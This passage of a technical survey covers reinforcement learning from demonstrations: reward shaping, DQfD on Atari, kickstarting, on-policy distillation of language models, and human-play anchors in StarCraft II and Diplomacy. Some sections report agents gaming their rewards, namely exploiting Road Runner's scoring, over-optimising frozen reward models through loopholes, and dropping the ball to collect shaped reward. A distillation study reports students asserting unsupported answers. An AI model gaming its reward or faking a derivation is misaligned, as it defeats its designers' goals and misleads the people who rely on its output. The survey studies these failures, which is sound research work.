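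We can check this with the bicycle on its row of four positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and no discounting. Suppose it moves from the second position to the third. The first learner, whose Q-values all start at 0, receives −1 + 3 = 2, so its prediction error is 2. The second learner receives −1 and estimates a value of 6 for the third position, for a total of 5. Its estimate for the second position was 3, so its error is also 2.

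The second learner's Q-values therefore always exceed the first's by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it does not affect which action has the highest Q-value. The usual ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values, so the two learners also choose actions the same way.

Potential-based shaping is thus an initial guess that experience corrects, which is consistent with its leaving the best policy unchanged. It can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where an agent must reach a goal, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial Q-values are too low.

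*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows on a 25-by-25 grid that even a perfect potential needs suitable initial Q-values. When the potential equals the optimal value of each state, the reward and shaping add up to zero for an optimal move and to less than zero for any other. If all Q-values start at zero, an optimal move therefore looks no better than an untried one, but if they start slightly below zero, it looks better as soon as the agent tries it.

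Wiewiora's proof applies to learners that store a separate Q-value for every state and action. In a neural network, updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the equivalence may not hold exactly.

### Turning demonstrations into a potential

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential from demonstrations. An action gets a high potential if the demonstrator took it in a similar state:

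Φ(s, a) = max exp( −‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ ).

The maximum is over the demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a. The potential is 1 in those states and falls towards 0 with distance from them. With σ = 0.2 and a distance of 0.5, it is about 0.54. If the demonstrator never took the action, the potential is 0.

This potential depends on the action as well as the state, which complicates its use as a shaping reward. The discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s, a), so they lower the learned value of demonstrated actions the most, and the learner has to add the potential back to rank actions correctly. Initializing the Q-values to Φ(s, a) avoids this problem because the agent then learns from the task reward alone.

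Brys and colleagues tested the idea on Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, using both initial values and shaping. A single 128-step demonstration made learning much faster. Another method, HAT, first trained a classifier to imitate the demonstrator and then gave the classifier's chosen actions an initial Q-value of 1. HAT needed longer demonstrations because the classifier learned little from short ones. With the longest demonstrations, HAT did better than their method, because the demonstrator made 5% of its moves at random and the classifier smoothed these out, while the potential preserved them.

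In a version of Super Mario Bros, the researchers used demonstrations only to set the agent's initial values, taking one run from each of four demonstrators, a human and three programs. The demonstrators' average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619 points. With each demonstrator's run, the agent learned at least as well as it did with HAT or without demonstrations. The human scored better than two of the programs, but a policy that merely imitated the human did worst of all because the human played inconsistently. The reinforcement learner could correct its initial values, so a poor demonstration harmed it less than it harmed an imitator.

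### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

An Atari game has too many possible screens for a table of Q-values. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead takes the screen as input and outputs a Q-value for each of 18 actions. It learns by sampling stored transitions (each a state, an action, the reward and the next state) from a replay buffer. Hester and colleagues' deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) adds human play to this method.

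DQfD starts with 750,000 training updates on demonstrations alone. Ordinary Q-learning would learn wrong values at this stage. In most states the demonstrator tried only one action, so the network's values for the other 17 are arbitrary, yet the update uses the highest value in the next state. Suppose the demonstrated action there is worth 1.0, and the network happens to give an untried action 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the update pushes the value of the preceding action towards 2.97, and that of the one before towards 2.94. An agent playing the game would discover the error by trying the overrated action, but it can't do this during pretraining, so the error spreads to earlier actions.

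DQfD prevents this with a margin loss:

J_E = max [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the expert's action, and the maximum runs over all actions a. The margin l is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the network values the expert's action at 1.0 and the next-highest action at 0.5. Adding the margin raises the second value to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the loss is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3. The loss is zero only when the expert's action is valued at least 0.8 above every other action. The designer chooses this margin rather than estimating from experience how much worse the other actions are.

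Three more losses complete the training objective:

- The one-step Q-learning loss makes each Q-value agree with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
- The ten-step loss does the same with ten rewards in a row, so that news of a reward reaches earlier states faster.
- A small penalty on large network weights discourages the network from memorising the few demonstrations.

The margin loss alone would train the network to rank the expert's action first, but the values would not be consistent from one step to the next, which would make them a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

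After pretraining, the agent plays the game and adds its own transitions to the replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, new transitions replace the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The Q-learning losses apply to all the data and the margin loss only to the demonstrations. The margin loss keeps pulling the agent towards human play throughout training, whereas starting from pretrained weights, as AlphaGo did, does not.

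The agent samples each transition with a probability proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is the latest prediction error, so the proportion of demonstrations can change during training. The constant ε is 1.0 for a demonstration and 0.001 for the agent's own experience. If a demonstration and one of the agent's own transitions both have an error of zero, the agent is about 16 times as likely to pick the demonstration. If both have an error of 1, it is only about 1.3 times as likely. In most games the proportion of demonstrations settled at a steady level, but in the hardest ones, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it rose over time. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

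### Results on 42 games

The experiment covered 42 randomly selected Atari games. A human played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. The baseline was a strong DQN trained without demonstrations, and a third agent only imitated the human.

Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the baseline in 41 games. On average, the baseline needed 83 million steps to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, which pure imitation never did.

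The advantage did not last in every game. Hester and colleagues also list each agent's average score over its best three million steps, and by this measure the baseline came out ahead in 22 of the 42 games, although often only slightly. Some of the differences were very large:

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation only | Baseline | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
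| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

Demonstrations made the most difference where the baseline rarely found a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD got much further than either alternative but still scored far below the human. In Private Eye, it did no better than imitation, so reinforcement learning seems to have added little. In Video Pinball, DQfD scored less than a fifth of the baseline's score. The permanent margin loss may have kept the agent close to mediocre human play, but no experiment tested this.

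Hester and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss harmed early performance almost as much.

DQfD also outperformed three rivals in these two games. Replay Buffer Spiking only fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start, while Human Experience Replay mixes them into every training batch. Like DQfD, Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories uses an imitation loss, though of a different form, and it did much better than the other two rivals. This suggests that simply storing demonstrations wasn't enough. However, DQfD had set records in both games, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

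### What the agent was playing for

Earlier DQN agents had treated every reward above 1 as 1. In Private Eye, an action worth 25,000 points therefore counted the same as one worth 10, although the human demonstrator was clearly playing for the larger reward. Hester and colleagues instead gave all their agents the logarithm of 1 plus the size of the reward, with the reward's original sign. With natural logarithms, 10 points become 2.4 and 25,000 become 10.1.

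This brings the agent's aim closer to the human's but does not make them identical. Ignoring discounting, the agent values five rewards of 10 points (12.0 in total) more than a single reward of 25,000 points. The logarithm changes the task reward itself, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply.

In Road Runner, agents usually learn to get high scores by exploiting the scoring in a way that looks very unlike human play, though Hester and colleagues do not describe the exploit. The game had the fewest demonstrations, and the best of them scored 20,200. DQfD stayed ahead of the baseline for the first 36 million steps and then matched it at around 50,000 points.

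DQfD probably learned the exploit too, since its score was about two and a half times that of the best demonstration and almost equal to the baseline's. If so, keeping the demonstrations and the margin loss throughout training did not keep the agent to human play, probably because the margin loss acts directly only on states that the human visited, and the exploit may lead to others. OpenAI had recommended imitation as a way to avoid such behaviour in its racing game, but an agent that also learns from the score is still rewarded for exploiting the game.

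### Demonstrations with a learned reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained DQfD agents on nine games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and a neural network called a reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. The agent used the model's output as its reward. In most runs, the annotator was a program that used the true score to compare up to 6,800 pairs.

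Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress without them. They hurt performance in Enduro, a driving game, because the human played relatively poorly and the agents could easily do better. Phasing out the margin loss during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It therefore seems best to relax the pull towards the demonstrator where the agent can find a better policy, and to keep it where the agent would make little progress without it.

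Some runs used human annotators, who were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. They still tended to reward behaviour that they thought would lead to success, as a designer does when adding a shaping reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that demonstrations guided exploration more consistently than the annotators' attempts at shaping.

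The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents over-optimised the predicted reward by exploiting loopholes, and it rose sharply while the true score collapsed. If these agents had demonstrations, as the method normally provides, the demonstrations did not prevent this. Exploitation did not persist when annotators kept comparing new clips during training, because they could mark the bad behaviour as soon as it appeared.

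Learning from demonstrations can also be sensitive to small visual differences. The researchers hid the on-screen score so that agents could not read it. When they accidentally hid it slightly differently in the demonstrations, the agents' scores fell to zero in the games where demonstrations mattered most.

### Demonstrations in recent value-based learning

Researchers still use demonstrations in these ways. A common method, simpler than DQfD's priorities, is to draw half of every training batch from demonstrations and half from the agent's own experience, as in one of the set-ups in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026).

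*Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared many such methods on simulated robot arms. Of the methods tested singly, this equal mix learned fastest, and adding an imitation loss slowed learning slightly. An imitation loss was essential in the DQfD experiments, but it may have mattered less here because the tasks gave frequent rewards and each came with at least 5,000 successful demonstrations from a trained agent. The learner also used the lower of two value estimates, which limits the damage from values that are too high by chance.

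A good starting policy is still useful when demonstrations are mixed into the training data. *XQCfD* (2026) argues that methods which only add demonstrations to the replay buffer miss much of the speed they could gain by starting from a behavioural clone.

Others use demonstrations to set the initial Q-values. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) does this with a handful of successful demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write a set of rules for playing small grid games and trained a clone of the resulting policy. They estimated the clone's average return from each observation and used it as the initial Q-value of every action there. The agent therefore began with estimates of which situations were promising but no preference among actions. By Wiewiora's theorem, a learner with a table of Q-values initialized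 this way would behave as if it had received potential-based shaping.

Kadkol and Wong tested how much bad advice the method could tolerate by substituting random actions for one or two of the eight skills in a game about unlocking a door. The agent still learned faster than a DQN without help. The agent also followed the advice on some of its exploratory moves, so the initial values may explain only part of the improvement.

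## Kickstarting a student agent from a teacher

Recordings like those used in DQfD cover only the situations that the demonstrator encountered. If the demonstrator is a trained agent, a program can compute its action probabilities in any situation. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) used this to train a new "student" agent with help from an older "teacher" agent.

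### How the teacher's advice enters training

Only the student acts. At each step, the program shows the student's observation x to the teacher as well, and the teacher returns its own action probabilities. The training loss is the usual reinforcement learning loss plus

λ H(π_T, π_S) = −λ Σ π_T(a|x) ln π_S(a|x),

where π_T is the teacher's policy, π_S the student's, and λ a weight that can change during training. As in behavioural cloning, minimising the cross-entropy H minimises the forward KL, here KL(π_T‖π_S). The added term is an auxiliary loss, so the student does not plan ahead to reduce it.

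Policy distillation, an older method, uses the same cross-entropy, but the teacher plays and the student learns to match it by supervised learning. The student therefore has the usual weaknesses of a clone. Kickstarting addresses these by letting the student act and learn from the task reward. Because the student needs only the teacher's action probabilities, the two networks can have different designs, which is rarely possible when a learner starts from another agent's weights.

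Schmitt and colleagues compare the teacher to an entropy bonus, which keeps an agent exploring by pulling its policy towards random choices. Random behaviour is not the final goal. They see the teacher as a more sensible default than randomness, with the same temporary purpose.

The weight λ then has to fall at the right time, and they used population-based training to adjust it. Many students train in parallel with different settings. Periodically, the program compares each student with a randomly chosen one, and if the other scores significantly better, the student copies its network weights and settings. The program also makes small random changes to the settings, so values of λ that help at the current stage tend to spread.

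### A small teacher and a large student

The experiment used DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a first-person 3D world, such as navigating mazes and foraging for food. Human performance on each task counts as 100, and scores are capped there, so superhuman performance on one task cannot make up for failure on another.

The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames. A much larger network scored 51.9 when trained from scratch for as long, and 56.9 with kickstarting. The kickstarted student reached a score of 30 about seven times faster than the one trained from scratch, and a score of 50 about one and a half times faster. These figures exclude the teacher's own 10 billion frames, so the method only saves time if a teacher already exists. Research teams often have one because they are trying a new design on a task that an earlier agent has already learned.

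### How long the teacher should stay

Schmitt and colleagues also tried fixed weights and weights that fell steadily to zero. In the table, "total pull" is the average weight multiplied by the number of frames, in billions.

| Weight on the teacher | Total pull | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| 1, falling to 0 over 1 billion | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
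| 1, falling to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| 2, falling to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| 1, falling to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 2, falling to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| 2, falling to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Population-based training | varies | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, all the kickstarted students were within about two points of one another, far ahead of the agent trained from scratch. The students with a constant weight hardly improved after that, and finished just above the teacher. We should expect this if the anchor changes which policy is best. In the earlier example with three actions, a forward KL penalty with a weight of 1 leaves the best action with a probability of only about 4%.

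The results for slow schedules are more surprising. One student's weight fell from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames, so for the remaining 6 billion it had the same objective as the agent trained from scratch. It still finished slightly behind that agent and about ten points behind the best students. An anchor that fades to zero doesn't change which policy is best in the end, but it can affect how close the student gets to that policy in the time available.

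Final scores rise until the total pull reaches 1 and then fall, whether the pull comes from a high weight or a long schedule. The pattern rests on a handful of settings, and each score averages the three best agents in a population. Differences of about a point therefore mean little, but the gap between about 60 and about 51 is more likely to be real.

Population-based training cut the weight to almost nothing by 2 billion frames. It outperformed the three slowest fading schedules but scored a few points below the three fastest. Schmitt and colleagues still recommend it because nobody knew beforehand which schedules would work.

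### Several teachers, including a bad one

A student can also have a different expert teacher for each task. Such a student scored 73.8 and reached a score of 50 in 0.85 billion frames, compared with 8.14 billion for an agent trained from scratch. A student that only imitated the experts, without any task reward, fell further and further behind.

One expert was trained to find and tag a single opponent in a laser-tag maze, but encounters were so rare that it never learned the task. Another expert had learned a version with three opponents, where rewards were more frequent. The student mastered both versions. Population-based training quickly reduced the weight on the failed expert to zero, and what the student learned from the other expert carried over to the single-opponent version. Overall, though, a single shared weight for all the teachers did almost as well, so being able to drop one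 teacher was not essential.

The students also learned skills that the loss does not explicitly target. In one maze task, the agent repeatedly restarts from a random place while the goal stays put, so remembering the layout helps. The agent trained from scratch never learned to do this, but the kickstarted student did because it had to remember what it had seen before a restart to predict the expert's moves afterward.

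### Teachers with a different aim

A teacher can also be good at a task that conflicts with the student's. In *REPAINT*, Tao, Genc and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated racing car to keep to the inner lane with a teacher that had learned to keep to the outer lane, and then the reverse. Although the weight on the teacher faded during training, the best scores with kickstarting were 331 and 300, compared with 394 and 345 from scratch. Cars that started from the teacher's network weights never fully lost the teacher's unwanted habits, perhaps because training had settled into a local optimum.

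A teacher trained toward an opposing goal can still help a student. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the teacher had learned under a penalty for being close to the goal. The student kickstarted from it took 73 training iterations to match the best score of an agent trained from scratch, which needed 173. The student may have learned from the teacher how to control the arm.

REPAINT adds a filter to kickstarting. The teacher also acts, the program scores the teacher's actions with the student's reward, and the student learns only from those that turned out better than expected by some margin. With this filter, the car scored 396 and 354, slightly above training from scratch, in about 30% fewer iterations.

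### Advice only where there is no reward

In 2021, DeepMind researchers used kickstarting across five generations of agents in XLand, a vast family of 3D games. The best agent of each generation became the teacher of the next, a little like the reference resets now used with language models. The weight on the teacher was 4 for the first 4 billion steps and 0 afterwards.

They also multiplied the loss at each step by 1 − r, where r is the previous reward, either 0 or 1, so the student received advice only when its last step had earned no reward. This was meant to help the student find rewards and leave it to work out the rest. It probably mattered most in the third generation. The first two generations had trained with a special reward to encourage exploration, under which an agent that achieved a goal could earn more by undoing it. Without the 1 − r factor, a student that copied such a teacher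 at the goal would have learned to leave it.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) kept the limit of 4 billion steps and kickstarted an agent with 265 million parameters from one with 23 million.

### When agreement is the whole objective

Developers of language models now use on-policy distillation, which trains a student on a teacher's judgement of the student's own output. After the student writes an answer, the teacher, often a larger model, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for a token is ln π_T − ln π_S, which averages to minus the reverse KL. There is usually no task reward. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, a 2026 study of language agents, logs the task reward but sets it to zero in training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) notes that the method can be implemented by changing one line of code for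 reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so that the teacher replaces the reference model.

On-policy distillation is attractive because it can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. From a starting score of 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In distillation the teacher scores every token, whereas a reward for the final answer gives one number for the whole text.

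Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show how this relates to an ordinary KL penalty. For any third policy π0, minimising KL(π‖π_T) is the same as maximising

E[ ln( π_T(y)/π0(y) ) ] − KL(π‖π0),

because π0 cancels. On-policy distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with β = 1 and a reward for answers that the teacher makes likelier than π0 does. The best policy is the teacher itself. If we multiply that reward by a factor w, the best policy becomes proportional to π0 (π_T/π0)^w. For example, if π0 gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2, then w = 2 gives 0.94 and 0.06.

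With w above 1, the student goes further than the teacher in the same direction. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of one model separately on mathematics and on programming, then distilled them back into the original. The student consistently outperformed its teachers only when w was above 1. Setting w above 1 would also exaggerate any bad behavior the teachers had learned.

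A low reverse KL is only a proxy for success. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher, but such behaviour can still be wrong. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) scored a student's answers by their average reward per token under two teachers. With either teacher, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one only about three times in four.

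A proxy of this kind can undo progress. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, then distilled its earlier version back into it. Its performance fell almost exactly to its old level. It fell just as far when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The student had moved towards the teacher's way of reasoning without gaining its higher scores.

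This pull is useful in other circumstances. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then brought the instruction-following score back to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. The new knowledge probably survived because the distillation used general chat prompts, whereas Li and colleagues trained on mathematics, the subject in which their student had improved.

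*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same model before and after reinforcement learning as two teachers. *D²-OPD* (2026) explains that the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' probabilities, and that a KL penalty keeps the student near its starting policy. The student then learns the change that reinforcement learning made in the teacher, without having to resemble the teacher in other ways.

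Training on the student's own output spares the student from unfamiliar situations, but it puts the teacher in them. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over answers that the student had partly written. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and it became unstable in its later stages when the limit was 10,000 or more.

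Problems can also arise when the teacher has information that the student lacks. In a common variant, the same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a reference solution. In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that students trained this way began to write as if they had seen the solution too. Across five model sizes, cases where the student asserted an unsupported answer and built a derivation around it rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 outputs, while average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.56% to 53.24%. When Wu and colleagues also let the student see a complete answer during training, such cases late in training fell by 45% and accuracy was 6.22 points higher. The teacher was the same in both experiments, so the harm came from training the student to match predictions that it lacked the information to make.

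## Staying close to human play in StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Kickstarting needs a teacher that already knows the task. When DeepMind developed AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II, no existing program could beat even strong casual players. The researchers therefore trained a network to imitate people and used it as the reference policy. Researchers at Meta later did something similar for the board game Diplomacy, where players need one another's help to make progress. A StarCraft player only has to beat an opponent, so comparing the two games can show whether human-like play only helps an agent learn or is also part of the designer's goal.

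### Why exploration fails in StarCraft II

Each StarCraft player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that a game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. AlphaStar's undiscounted task reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that early decisions, such as which units to build, often show their effects only much later, when the armies meet.

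Vinyals and colleagues use air units to show why exploration is hard in StarCraft II. Suppose an agent wins half its games with ground units and could win 60% with skilful use of aircraft. To get there, it must put up the right buildings, produce the aircraft and learn to control them, a sequence it is very unlikely to find by chance. At first it will use aircraft badly and win perhaps 30% of its games. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent less likely to build them, so it never gets the practice it needs.

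The same process can also narrow what an agent already knows. DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* explains that an agent concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve. The others then look weaker for lack of practice, and the agent abandons them. DeepMind thinks a system without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies in StarCraft II.

### Three uses of human games

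AlphaStar started from a clone of human play, trained on 971,000 recorded StarCraft II games by players in the top 22% and then on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Without any reinforcement learning, the clone ranked above 84% of human players.

First, every agent started with the clone's weights. AlphaStar trained in a "league", a growing population in which main agents learned to beat everyone else while "exploiters" looked for weaknesses in other agents. Each time they added a copy of themselves to the league, some exploiters returned to the clone's weights and others had a 25% chance of doing so. The league therefore kept gaining new opponents trained from the clone.

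Second, training continually minimised the KL divergence between the clone and the current policy. As in kickstarting, this was an auxiliary loss and not part of the reward.

Third, the researchers gave the policy network a summary of a human game, which they called z, and rewarded the agent for following it. This summary had two parts:

- The build order listed the first 20 units and buildings that the player constructed.
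- The cumulative statistics recorded which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game.

During supervised training, the researchers set z to zero 10% of the time, so the network also practiced playing without instructions. During reinforcement learning, they drew z at random from human games. An agent might therefore have to try an air strategy even if it currently won more often with ground units.

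One reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, which is the number of items one must insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other. If the human built a worker, a barracks and a factory, and the agent skipped the barracks, the distance is 1. Another used the Hamming distance between their cumulative statistics, which is the number of entries that differ. If the human used aircraft but no tanks, and the agent used tanks but no aircraft, the distance increases by 2.

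Each type of reward was active with a probability of 25% and had its own value function, which predicted it separately from the chance of winning. The training loss still added all their contributions together, so while such a reward was active, the agent could gain by resembling the human even if this made it less likely to win.

These are shaping rewards, so AlphaStar combined anchoring with shaping. An agent can't collect them forever as the bicycle agent did, because a distance can fall only to zero. But they lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. If the agent earned a reward for each reduction in the edit distance, its rewards over a whole game would add up to the initial distance minus the final one. Copying the human's opening would then earn more shaping reward than a better opening that differed from it. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it adds the same total to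 every game from a given start.

AlphaStar limited this problem by also training without z, which left the agent free to choose its own strategy. The agents used this unconditional policy when they played against people. The shaping rewards could therefore widen the range of strategies the network practised without dictating its strategy in those games.

### What each use contributed

Vinyals and colleagues added these uses of human data one at a time and measured the results in Elo, a rating scale on which a larger gap between two players means the stronger one is more likely to win. A bot that never acts is rated 0.

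| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Supervised learning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL loss | 1,400 |
| The same, with z and its rewards as well | 1,540 |

The agent without human data did worse than the game's own Very Easy bot, which scored 418. Starting from the clone's weights helped a great deal, but further training added only 84 points to the clone's score. With the KL loss, training added 464 points. This suggests that reinforcement learning without an anchor lost much of the useful variety in the clone, and that the KL loss preserved enough of it for the agent to build on. Adding z raised the score by another 140 points, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing z from that of the rewards for following it.

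The experiment was much smaller than the full training run. It used only main agents, on one map and in one match-up, Protoss against Protoss (Protoss is one of the game's three races). It ran for 10¹⁰ steps, which takes a little over two days at AlphaStar's usual training speed, whereas the full run took 44 days. An anchor that helps early can hold an agent back later, as happened in kickstarting when the weight on the teacher stayed constant. The Elo figures therefore show that the KL loss helped early in training, but not that it still helped at the end.

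The anchor evidently did not keep AlphaStar near the clone's level. On Battle.net, the game's official online service, the clones were rated 3,607 for Protoss, 3,947 for Terran and 3,544 for Zerg. The final agents reached 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players. Diego Schwimer, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, described AlphaStar's strategies and style as "entirely its own". A lasting anchor limited the kickstarted students much more, but they differ from AlphaStar in too many ways to say why.

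### How long the human influence lasted

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt much of AlphaStar at Tencent for the Zerg race only, with far less computing power. During training, the main agent's openings drifted away from the human build orders, although it had the same kind of reward as AlphaStar for following them and a KL loss towards the clone in the first four minutes of each game. When the researchers kept all the rewards for following z active in every game, the drift nearly stopped, but the agent improved much more slowly. They therefore went back to activating the rewards with a probability of 25%.

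The input z also lost its influence, and by the end, giving the main agent a different human game to follow hardly changed its strategy. Han and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened to AlphaStar, so they examined its published games. In matches between two Zerg players, AlphaStar seemed to build only four kinds of unit. This may mean that exploration had failed, or that a good Zerg player doesn't need more variety.

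When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's league, their agents also settled on a few kinds of unit within five days. In response, the researchers made more specialised reference policies by fine-tuning the clone on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy. They used the six resulting policies as starting weights and anchors for new exploiters. In a few critical situations, they also added a KL loss towards hand-written rules, such as preparing a defence against aircraft after seeing signs of them. A designer can drop such a loss once the agent has explored the right responses. The league then kept a much wider range of units, and the main agent won nine of ten games against two players ranked Master, a high tier on Battle.net.

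Other researchers have also reduced the computation needed for training. *SCC* combined imitation with reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the computation. Its agent beat top professionals in a live event and found strategies that its developers had not seen in human games. Huang (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports a superhuman agent that needed orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar, thanks partly to exploiters with specific goals. Liu, Pang and colleagues, in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, instead extracted common sequences of actions from expert human play and had the agent choose among them, which cut the number of options about tenfold. This makes exploration easier without any penalty for departing from human choices, but the agent can only combine the sequences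 it has.

### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win outright. All players write down orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another to push out a defender, and players can support one another's units. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 1/7, or 14.3%.

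Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play, with no human data or shaping rewards. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. So it had learned the moves and tactics well, even though there are often more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn.

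With seven players, the same method gave very different results. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data, scored 11.0%, which is below an equal share, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA thus played well among players like itself but not among players who followed human habits.

Diplomacy allows many incompatible ways of cooperating. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but they have to agree on who attacks and who supports. A support order that doesn't match the attack exactly achieves nothing. Each convention can work well in a population that shares it, and self-play gives an agent no reason to settle on the one that people use. Even two DORA agents from separate training runs could not work well together. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% among six copies of the first.

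Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from a clone of human play. They kept the original clone to suggest moves during training and updated only the network that evaluated positions. This agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. The benefit of human data therefore depended on which opponents the agent faced.

### Searching near human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put a KL penalty into the search that an agent performs before each move. Their method, piKL, works as follows in Diplomacy:

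1. A clone of human players suggests up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action includes orders for all of that player's units.
2. A value network estimates the scores that would follow from each combination of actions.
3. The program repeatedly simulates the players' choices. Each player shifts towards actions that have scored well against the others, but pays a penalty for departing from the clone.
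4. The agent plays according to the average of its simulated policies.

As the simulation continues, each player's policy approaches the KL-penalised optimum for a single decision, π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where π0 is the clone and r(a) is the action's average score against the other players' choices.

The penalised search corrects some of the clone's errors. Suppose the clone gives a 5% chance to a blunder whose expected score is 0.2 lower than that of a reasonable move. At β = 0.1, the penalised policy divides the blunder's odds by e², or about 7.4, which reduces its chance to about 0.7%. If the difference in score were much smaller, the clone's probabilities would barely change.

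With β = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. With β = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. The benefit was less clear in a mixed pool of agents, where piKL scored 32.9% and a similar search without the penalty scored 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

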